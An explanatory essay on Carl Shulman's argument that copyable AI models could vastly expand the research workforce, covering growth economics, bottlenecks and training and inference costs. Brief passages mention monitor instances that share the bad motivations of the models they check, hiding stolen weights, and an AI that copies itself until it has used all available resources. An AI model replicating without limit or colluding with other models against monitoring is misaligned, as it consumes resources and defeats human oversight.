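# Carl Shulman's argument that trained AI models can be copied and trained scientists cannot

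## What Shulman said about educating people and copying models

Carl Shulman researches how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change science, the economy and the security of human societies. In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long two-part interview with him, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. At the time Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

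Much of what Shulman told Patel rests on a difference between people and software. A scientist needs about twenty years of education and cannot be duplicated, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied to any suitable computer and run there. He concluded that capable AI could multiply the research workforce thousands of times over, and that much of the new workforce would work on improving AI itself. He granted (part 2, 02:24:57) that these views were contrarian and that few people held them.

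A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the program turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusting the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to do work, and it uses computing power every time, whereas training happens once. A copy is a duplicate of the file of weights, which does nothing while it is only stored on a disk. An instance is a copy that is running on hardware and doing a task.

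Storing a copy of a model can take far less hardware than running an instance of it. At 00:59:51 in part 2, Patel asked whether a very big model could be hidden on a single gaming GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI calculation). Shulman answered that storage is cheap but agreed that running the model is not. He gave the example of weights that fill 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so an operator would need between 500 and 1,000 of them just to hold the model. Those chips could then handle many tasks at once, so together they could do more than one worker's job. But someone who stole the file and had only one GPU could not run an instance.

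### The argument in five premises

The contrast between a scientist and a set of weights is a summary of separate remarks that Shulman made over several hours, often while answering questions about other subjects, such as chip supply or primate brains. Taken in order, the remarks form an argument with five premises. The times below come from part 1 and mark the start of a question or an answer in the transcript.

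1. Expertise is slow to build in a person. At 00:18:38 Shulman put the education behind a PhD at about 20 years, or more for people who take a slow route. At 02:05:59 he compared a child with a new GPU. Every brain grows its own connections, partly at random, and has no port through which anyone could load a file, so the child has to learn everything from scratch.
2. Expertise dies with its owner. At 00:48:00 he described Tasmania, whose small population lost some of its fishing techniques. If only a few people know a skill and they die, the skill goes with them. At 01:40:21 he listed what humans cannot do: live long enough for really intensive training, build other software into their brains, copy themselves, or run at high speed.
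3. Weights copy exactly. At 00:07:41 he compared AI software to Microsoft Windows, of which a customer can have as many copies as Microsoft will sell. Chip makers build GPUs so precisely, he added at 02:05:59, that a new one with the right file will run an AI "just as capable as any other".
4. Hardware sets how many instances run. Someone with twice as many computers can run two instances where one ran before, and put them on two different design problems (again at 00:07:41). Each computer costs money, however often its owner has copied the software.
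5. An instance can do a researcher's work. Shulman stated this as a condition: *if* an AI worker can substitute for a human. Everything else depends on it.

If all five hold, the supply of researchers depends on how many chips exist and how many it takes to do one researcher's work, and no longer on births, schools and universities.

Books and teaching carry knowledge across generations, and Shulman himself said that humanity came to accumulate techniques faster than it lost them. When an expert dies, a large society therefore loses only that person's trained ability, which a successor must spend years acquiring again. Copying a model, by contrast, preserves its trained ability exactly, but it also reproduces the model's faults. Shulman raised this as a safety problem at 02:39:20, saying that if developers use some instances of a model to monitor others, the monitors may share any bad motivation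 they are supposed to catch.

Patel pressed hardest on whether an instance could do the job. Shulman conceded at 01:12:18 that a self-driving car with ten times the accident rate of a human driver loses more in insurance than it saves in wages, and that plenty of other work has a similar threshold, below which partial automation is worth little. He expected the problem to shrink as AI became more reliable. When Patel replied that unreliable AI could hardly speed up the research that would make it reliable, Shulman answered, "this is why we're not there yet". He expected change because developers were increasing the computing power behind their models much faster than in earlier decades, but that trend leaves open whether an instance could do the job.

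Another of Patel's doubts, at 01:03:30, was that a million human researchers include hundreds of extraordinary ones, whereas a million copies of one model all have the same ability. Shulman first replied that in fields such as solar power, more investment and effort had reliably brought progress. This does not quite answer Patel, because the people behind that progress differed from one another. Shulman gave a better answer at 01:24:15, when he said that an AI with the full range of human abilities should be compared with peak human performance, so developers would be copying something like the best researcher and not the average one. This addresses the level of ability but not the lack of variety, since a million copies of one excellent researcher may still overlook the same things.

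### The workforce estimate

At 00:18:38 in part 1, Shulman said that chip factories in 2023 were making tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. He supposed that each GPU ran software that was as efficient as a human mind, could learn from as few examples as a person needs, and had no major weaknesses. Such a system could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times the hours of a normal job. It would have more education than any human, concentrate better than all but the most driven people, and perform at the level of the best in the field. He estimated that each GPU would therefore do the work of 40 existing workers, maybe more, and that the workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

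The sum is simple. Taking the low end of his range for chips:

10 million GPUs × 40 workers per GPU = 400 million workers

That is ten thousand times a human workforce of, say, 40,000. The longer week accounts for a factor of about 4.2 (168 hours divided by 40), which leaves a factor of a little under ten for skill, education and focus. Shulman did not break that part down, but he observed that the most capable people earn far more than the average. The conclusion depends little on this factor, because the result without it is still 42 million.

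The estimate depends far more on the assumption that one GPU can run one human-level worker. If each worker took a hundred GPUs, the same ten million chips would yield 4 million workers. At ten thousand GPUs per worker, they would yield 40,000, no more than the number of people already employed. The estimate also assumes that a whole year's chips go to research, although Shulman expected AI systems to have plenty of paying work elsewhere. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the more cautious claim that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

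Shulman placed his figure well after the start of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement arrives faster than the last. Human-level AI, he said, would already be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". The explosion would have to begin with weaker systems, which he described at 00:24:31. Developers might run a weak model thousands of times to match one human worker. They could ask it the same question many times and take a majority vote, or have it search through many possible moves, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did. The model could also write more practice problems for its successor than any human staff could. Copying models is therefore somewhat useful before any single instance can do a researcher's whole job, at least where the work divides into small pieces.

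When Patel asked at 01:32:43 whether he literally meant a million copies thinking about one problem, Shulman called that a lower bound. Often he meant an "effective population", the number of people needed to get the same effect. He pictured a mix of models rather than hundreds of millions of identical researchers. Developers would spend some of their chips on larger, more capable models, which would act as researchers and managers, and would leave the easy tasks to large numbers of small models.

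### One education for every instance

Copying also makes it worthwhile to give a model more education than any person could complete. A university has to teach a thousand people to get a thousand chemists, but a developer trains one model and every copy starts with everything it learned. At 00:18:38 Shulman said it had become normal to train models on the internet, published books and the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. He said that no human has a thousand years of experience with TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, and elsewhere he spoke of a million years of education.

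He gave a biological reason why no animal comes close. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in any three months, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving thirty months to use what it learned in that time. The chance of surviving childhood thus falls exponentially as childhood gets longer, while the cost of a longer training run grows roughly in line with the computing power it uses. At 00:54:16 Shulman applied Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind researchers' rule for matching the amount of training data to the size of a model. By that rule, a brain of human size would do best with many millions of years of education.

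Counting a model's reading in years overstates its advantage, though. In the same answer, Shulman said that brains learned more efficiently than the AI models of the time. Some of a model's reading only makes up for its slower learning, so a million years of reading need not produce a million years' worth of expertise.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument is much older than the models Shulman applied it to in 2023. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that human-level AI would prove too hard to write, and that engineers would instead create an "upload" by scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. Copies of an upload need no childhood or professional training; "they are immediately ready to become productive members of society." Their number could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, if someone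 paid. Hanson compared the economics to those of software, where a producer recovers a large initial cost by charging more per copy than each additional copy costs to make.

Hanson's example was an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn a living. Wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level that any such upload will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers end up as copies of one person. Hanson also saw limits. People learn most jobs largely by working alongside colleagues, so copies would need time to settle in, and a family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members think alike. Patel raised the same worry about variety in the interview, nearly three decades later. In remarks to Gizmodo, Hanson contrasted emulations with people much as Shulman did. He said humans "take decades to build" and need individual training,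 but you could make a billion good lawyers from one emulated brain trained as a good lawyer.

Shulman took this up in 2010, citing Hanson. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), he expected emulated brains to be cheap to copy and able to run faster than human ones. Their owners would keep making copies until computer rents rose, and wages fell, to the same level. He also suggested, as he did not in the 2023 interviews, that an owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. In an Oxford seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), he had already described intelligent programs in general as cheap to copy.

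That October, Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on how hardware limits the running of copies, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg (2010) explained in *Why early singularities are softer* that if the first human-level AI arrives early, it will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies. If software holds it back until computers are far more powerful than it requires, its makers can run many copies at once. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), citing the talk's published version, wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that the first AI takes research but each further instance takes only copying, so buyers will add instances until one more would earn less than its computing costs.

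By 2023 Shulman had a reason to expect many instances of a model even if human-level AI arrived early. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. He told Patel (at 01:34:37) that a developer with enough chips for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could use them to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

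## What economic theory predicts when workers can be copied

Hundreds of millions of extra researchers would speed up progress only if research did not get harder as fast as the workforce grew. Shulman approached this through what he called input-output curves, which compare the research a field does with the improvement it gets. His main example, at 00:02:52 in part 1 of his interview with Patel, came from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period in question, the computing power that a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research labour behind the improvement rose 18-fold. In doublings:

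Computing per dollar: 1,000,000 = 2^19.93, or 19.93 doublings

Research labour: 18 = 2^4.17, or 4.17 doublings

19.93 ÷ 4.17 ≈ 4.8 doublings of output per doubling of labour

Each doubling of computing took about 16% more research than the one before. Some people take the resulting 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will peter out, which is a reasonable worry as long as people do the research, because cheaper computing does not produce more engineers. If AI does the research, cheaper computing means more instances, and so more researchers, for the same money. Doubling the workforce then provides enough research for 4.8 doublings of computing, each of which doubles the workforce again.

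Shulman thought the ratio had fallen somewhat by 2023, as Moore's law (the long-run doubling of the transistors on a chip) approached its end. The ratio also attributes all the progress to researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken growing amounts of capital as well as labour.

Ord also sets out an equation from growth economics that shows how high the ratio has to be. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, then:

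rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, steady growth yields λ/β doublings of technology for each doubling of labour, which is Shulman's ratio. If A is instead the efficiency of AI software, and AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, the workforce becomes C × A and the exponent on A rises to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if that exponent is above one, which happens whenever λ/β is above one.

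### A worked example of the software loop

Shulman expected the feedback to start with software. Better software can run immediately on every GPU a developer already has, whereas a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards. In 2023 he estimated that software improvements alone doubled effective compute every eight months. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the calculation a program needs counts as a doubling.) He guessed that each doubling would take 25% to 35% more effort than the last (01:34:37).

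The following sum is an illustration built on those figures. It takes 30% as the increase in effort, and supposes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that software twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Each doubling then needs 1.3 times the work and has 2 times the workers, so it takes 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 times as long as the one before:

8 + 5.2 + 3.4 + 2.2 + … = 8 ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 23 months

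At 25% the total is 21 months, and at 35% it is 25 months. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take 20 months, while the tenth takes about five days.

Progress speeds up only if the effort needed for each doubling rises more slowly than the workforce. If each doubling took twice the effort of the last, the extra workers would only offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling would take eight months. If effort more than doubled each time, progress would slow. If effort rises by 30% each time, output doubles about 2.6 times for each doubling of labour, which is less favourable than the historical figure for hardware but still well above one.

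Taken literally, the sum fits infinitely many doublings into 23 months, which Shulman did not expect. He said the doublings would get faster until developers ran out of software improvements that their hardware allowed, and then slow down. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar sum in 1985, in which computing speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another half a year, and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

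Ord shows that shrinking doubling times are not enough to make growth infinite at a finite date. An improvement speeds up research only after researchers have devised it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, but months for a better method of large-scale training. For growth to become infinite at a finite date, the generation time must also fall quickly towards zero. If it stops falling at some minimum and each generation brings the same proportional gain, growth becomes exponential, which can still be very fast. For example, with a minimum of one month and one doubling per generation, software would improve 4,096-fold in a year.

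The eight-month starting point now looks slow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that Shulman's figure implies. At the sixfold rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months, which would shorten the sum from 23 months to 13. But developers achieved these rates while also buying many more chips. Shulman warned at 00:15:22 that some apparent software progress comes from having more computing power for experiments and larger models, so a loop on a fixed stock of chips might begin more slowly.

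The process would also build up gradually. Shulman considered it to have started once AI contributed about as much to research as people did. A tool that raises productivity by 0.1%, as he supposed the fax machine had, would not start it. A tool that doubles the output of AI researchers would cut the doubling time from eight months to four, and the resulting better AI would give a larger boost the next time.

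### Labour as an accumulable input

Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. A company can use this year's profits to buy more machines, but investment cannot quickly increase the number of adults, so most growth models treat the workforce as roughly fixed over short periods. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines how these models change when AI can substitute for workers, so that spending on chips adds to the labour force. It defines explosive growth as 30% a year or more, about ten times the usual rate.

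Their simpler model has no technological progress. Doubling both workers and machines only doubles output, but the economy can now buy both. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put the cost at $15,000, based on chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, and many countries have saved that much. However, the estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and a cost ten times higher would rule out explosive growth at any realistic saving rate.

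Adding research to the model makes growth accelerate. For the United States economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply only about 0.32 doublings of productivity per doubling of research effort, which is far below the ratio for computer chips and too low for ideas alone to sustain the feedback. But the economy also accumulates machines and AI workers, and the two effects add up. If doubling that stock doubles output, the combined effect is 1 + 0.32 = 1.32. Anything above one gives increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Returns would still be increasing if doubling the stock raised output by only a little over 60%.

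Shulman thought the closest precedent was the long-run growth of humanity (01:08:40). People invented farming, which fed more people, who invented more things. He cited the economist Michael Kremer, who compared regions that had long been isolated and found faster technological progress where the connected population was larger. Ord summarises Kremer's 1993 paper as finding that the population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size at the time.

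The loop broke as countries became richer and families had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu date this demographic transition to around 1900 and note that growth in world output stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed in richer countries. Copying could restore the loop, since income would buy chips to run more workers. The workforce would also no longer be limited by human reproduction, which Shulman estimated can increase a population by at most about 4% a year. The historical evidence is open to dispute, because estimates of ancient populations and output are unreliable and some economists give more weight to institutions than to population size. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

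Thomas Malthus argued two centuries ago that population tends to grow until it presses against the food supply, and a population that can copy itself raises the same problem. Shulman told Patel (part 2, 02:47:11) that even if most AI systems and their owners did not want more copies, a single one that did could keep making them until it had used all the resources it could get. He imagined a tax on natural resources that paid an equal income to every mind. Those that wanted to replicate would do so almost at once, until each share barely covered the cost of running one more mind. Total output could rise sharply while the income of a typical copy fell to subsistence, much as in Hanson's example of the lawyers. Shulman thought societies could prevent this, for instance by requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth.

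### Increasing returns from training once

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, identified a source of increasing returns that AI workers have and human workers lack. Because one training run serves every instance, a developer with more chips can both run more instances and train a better model for all of them.

Epoch AI's derivation needs two assumptions. Let T be the computing power spent on training, I the computing power spent on inference, and f(T, I) the resulting output.

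1. With a given model, twice the inference gives twice the output. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) depends only on training.
2. Developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. If they divide training by x, they can keep output the same by multiplying inference by x^c. So f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

A developer can make this trade by giving a small model extra training so that it is cheap to run, or by running a weaker model many times on the same problem. Since the second equation holds for any x, set x equal to T:

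f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

g(1) is a constant, so output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In that case, doubling both training and inference multiplies output by 2 × 2 = 4. If c were 0.5, the same doubling would multiply output by 2.8, and if c were zero, by 2.

Epoch AI also models a toy economy that consists only of chips, which are used to make more chips. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training doubles too, and if c = 1, the growth rate also doubles. Epoch AI calls many of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that chips never wear out.

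They also note that the formula has limits, since developers can usually trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude. The result still holds if training and inference grow together and the ratio between them stays within fixed bounds. A firmer limit is the minimum computation that every product needs. No model can write a word with less than one operation, so beyond some point further training cannot reduce the computation needed. The formula also leaves out prices, which would fall as AI output grew. It therefore supports increasing returns only for a limited number of doublings. The first assumption may also fail for research. Twice as many instances can translate twice as many documents, but twice as many researchers may partly repeat each other's work, which is why growth economists allow λ to be below one.

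### Weak links

All these models give copied labour a large effect because they let it replace human labour nearly everywhere. The main objection, developed by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is that production is a chain of tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest. He observes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test (Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

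Suppose a project takes 100 days and 10 of them cannot be shortened. Even if AI does the other 90 days' work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so adding copies cannot make it more than ten times faster.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If AI performs tasks that make up a share s of costs with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

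(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, and automating 90% of the work gives the tenfold limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which lowers the limit to 2.7-fold. On their figures, infinitely productive software would raise American output by less than 2%, and infinitely productive AI in cognitive jobs worth a third of the economy would raise it by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same cognitive automation would more than triple output. The formula leaves out any gain from people moving from automated jobs to the remaining ones.

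The same kind of limit changes the course of the software loop above. The table again assumes that each doubling requires 30% more work and doubles the AI workforce, but in the last column 10% of the work always proceeds at its original speed.

| Doubling | Months if AI speeds up all the work | Months if 10% cannot be sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 3rd | 3.4 | 4.4 |
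| 4th | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 6th | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 7th | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 8th | 0.4 | 5.4 |

With the bottleneck, the doublings get faster until the fifth and then slow down, because the work keeps getting harder while the extra copies help less and less. A small fixed share is enough to turn explosive growth into a temporary speedup.

The central question is therefore whether the share stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. To build their history of automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over each year,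 which they call a "heroic measurement". In both their model and Shulman's argument, growth explodes once AI can do everything. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Shulman's reply to economists

Shulman had accepted part of this objection in 2023. When Patel suggested that the slowest human researchers would set the pace of a whole AI laboratory, he said there was "a lot of truth to it" (01:20:42). He added that stronger bottlenecks would delay more of the gains until AI could do the whole job. In 2024 he answered economists at greater length in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can learn any job a person can.

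Shulman argued that past computers had a modest economic effect because they could do few tasks. Billions of times more arithmetic did not make the economy billions of times larger, because the other inputs did not keep up. Historically, doubling the world's computing power had raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expected that fraction to rise to one or more as AI became able to replace whole workers, because doubling a place's population normally doubles its output once capital has caught up.

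Shulman thinks many proposed bottlenecks depend on tacitly dropping the assumption that AI can do what people do. People learn management, marketing and entrepreneurship, so AI of the kind he was discussing could learn them too. The same reasoning applies to Jones's example of choosing a hypothesis. This answers the economists only if such AI exists, and it leaves open how long partial automation might last.

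Physical work is a harder case, because software needs people or robots to carry it out. Shulman expected people to act as hands for AI at first, following its instructions through phones and headsets, until factories had built enough robots. When the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that chip factories take years to build, Shulman replied that ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips, expand much more slowly than they could because they fear that demand will fall and struggle to find and train skilled staff. He argued that enormous returns on chips would remove that fear and that copied engineers would relieve the staff shortage.

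He also argued that a bottleneck can leave room for very large gains. Farming once made up most of the economy and now makes up very little of it, yet people are hundreds of times richer than before the Industrial Revolution. If AI could not improve a sector that started at 1% of the economy, and that sector grew to 99% because everything else had become cheap, total consumption would have risen a hundredfold or more. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same hundredfold gain when σ is 0.5, but only about a sevenfold gain at their preferred value of 0.3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human checking of AI's work as a candidate for that sector. Even if a bottleneck limits the total gain, the economy could still approach that limit quickly, since growth of 30% a year would produce a tenfold gain in under nine years.

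Shulman made one exception, for processes that need a fixed amount of calendar time. Extra copies could not shorten a pregnancy, speed up a crystal that takes days to grow, or observe 80 years of human brain development in less than 80 years. He expected parallel experiments and computer simulations to avoid most such delays in chemistry and materials science. He had not found a delay that would prevent fast growth, but he invited others to suggest some. Wiblin thought slow experiments in the physical and social sciences were the most plausible candidates.

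## What it costs to train a scientist and to run a copied model

Shulman's figure of 20 years to train a PhD is, if anything, too low. In 2024 the median age of people earning a US research doctorate in science or engineering was 30.7, according to *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency behind an annual survey of new doctorate holders. Someone who started school at five or six would reach that age about 25 years later, including any breaks. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a median of eight years for the last stage, from bachelor's degree to doctorate.

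Most new doctorate holders do not yet lead research. *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that scientists win their first major NIH grant at a median age of about 42, or 41 if they hold a PhD. Scientists spend part of that extra decade after the doctorate learning and part of it competing for posts and money. Instances of a model would similarly have to compete for chips.

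The economist Benjamin Jones found that, over the twentieth century, innovators began making important contributions later in life. He attributed this to the growing stock of knowledge that each generation must learn before adding to it. Recent data do not show the delay still growing. The median time from bachelor's degree to doctorate in science and engineering rose from 7.3 years in 1974 to 9.3 in 1994, then fell back to 8.0. The age at first NIH grant rose through the 1990s and 2000s and then levelled off. But if Jones is right, the growth of knowledge adds years of study for every new scientist. Copying a textbook costs almost as little as copying a file of weights, but every reader still has to spend hours studying it.

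### Training a model and copying the file

A large training run takes weeks or months. Developers seldom publish the cost, but in 2023 Patel estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of frontier training has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Three years of growth at that rate would raise Patel's estimate to between $2 billion and $4 billion, although a general trend is a poor guide to any one model. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

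The resulting file is cheap to store and send. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model in May 2026 by Epoch AI's index, and anyone can download it. Its trillion weights, at half a byte each, fill 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send that in under seven minutes. If a cloud company charges 2 cents per gigabyte a month for storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for sending data out, storing the file costs $10 a month and sending it once costs $45. Even Shulman's example of 80 terabytes, 160 times larger, would cost $1,600 a month to store.

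All instances share the cost of the training run. A $4 billion run spread over a million instances costs $4,000 per instance. This sharing produces the increasing returns in Epoch AI's model of training and inference.

### Why inference is the main expense

A language model produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. For each new token, the chips have to read weights from their fast memory, so even one instance of Shulman's 80-terabyte model needs about 1,000 chips. However, once the chips have read a block of weights, they can apply it to many tasks before reading the next.

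Epoch AI calculates the effect of serving many users at once for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and each additional user adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds of reading. In this simplified calculation, the rack takes 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and 1.3 seconds to write that many for each of 870 users. Beyond 870 users, the chips' arithmetic speed limits total output, so adding users no longer increases it. The calculation somewhat overstates the time needed to serve a lone user, because Kimi needs only part of its weights for any one token. But the saving is large for models in general. The chip designer Reiner Pope told Patel that serving users separately can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together.

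The saving shrinks as the model's context (the text it is already working with) gets longer, because the model also has to process that text for every new token. The figure of 870 users assumes requests of 8,000 tokens. With 25,000 tokens, which is typical of AI coding agents, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users. An instance that has to keep a long research project in its context therefore costs far more to run than one that answers short questions.

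### How quickly a chip pays for itself

At 01:53:34 in part 1, Shulman argued that a GPU costing tens of thousands of dollars would repay its price within a few weeks if it could do work worth $100 an hour. A $30,000 chip would take 300 hours, or 12.5 days. This assumes that one chip runs one worker. More generally:

hours to repay = (number of chips × price per chip) ÷ (number of instances × earnings per hour)

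If one instance needs 30 chips to itself, repayment takes 9,000 hours, about a year. If one instance occupies all 1,000 chips in the 80-terabyte example, repayment takes 34 years. But if those chips run 1,000 instances at once, it takes 300 hours again. The claim depends on how many paying tasks the chips can run at once.

Epoch AI's figures allow the same calculation for a real model. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on request length. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens. The table divides Epoch AI's totals by the number of chips and assumes that each chip and its share of the rack cost $50,000.

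| Length of request (tokens) | Output per chip per hour (tokens) | Revenue per chip per hour | Hours to repay $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 21 million | $85 | 600 |
| 25,000 | 6.4 million | $25 | 2,000 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 million | $2 | 24,000 |

Repayment takes 25 days with short requests, 12 weeks with typical coding requests and nearly three years with very long ones. The last figure is too long, because customers also pay for the text they send in. In other respects the table makes repayment times too short, since it leaves out electricity and buildings and assumes that the chips are never idle. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, which suggests that chips in ordinary use produce much less than the table assumes.

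Shulman's calculation also assumes that the owner of a chip can charge a human wage. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 did on Epoch AI's index. If it uses as many tokens, a chip running it on typical coding requests could do 6 to 64 hours of an engineer's work every hour. Over a full week, that equals the work of 27 to 270 engineers, but only on tasks the model can do. Shulman's figure of 40 workers per GPU falls within that range.

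At $50 an hour, even the low end of that range would repay the chip in about a week. At Moonshot's prices, repayment takes 12 weeks, and customers keep the difference. Competition between sellers pushes the price of AI work towards the cost of running the models, so owners can expect Shulman's very fast repayment only while chips are scarce.

### How many instances the world can run

Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users will accept. At that speed, the 3.4 million chips could run about 570 million instances of a model like Kimi K2.6 on short requests, 170 million on typical coding requests or 14 million on very long ones. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Enough hardware therefore already exists to run hundreds of millions of instances, as long as each works with a fairly short context.

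It is much less certain how many human workers these instances could match. Denain and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's inference chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. Based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that would match 80 million workers. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks, it would match 2.4 million to 24 million. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The leading AI companies employed around 10,000 people. An estimate based on the computing power of the brain, the approach Erdil and Besiroglu used for the cost of an AI worker, would give about 100,000 workers.

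Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year. If that continued and the work per token stayed the same, the 7 million would have become 28 million by October 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so the supply of instances can respond to demand within a few years, while the supply of scientists takes decades to respond.

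Demand for tokens may be growing even faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic had already reduced users' quotas at busy times. A developer that gave all its chips to research would have to turn away customers who pay for much of its hardware.

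### Falling prices and the cost of the best work

The same chips can run more instances as software improves. In Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had put the fall at between fivefold and tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this, since AI chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year. Some of the rest may reflect thinner profit margins, which lower prices for customers but don't let the same chips run more instances.

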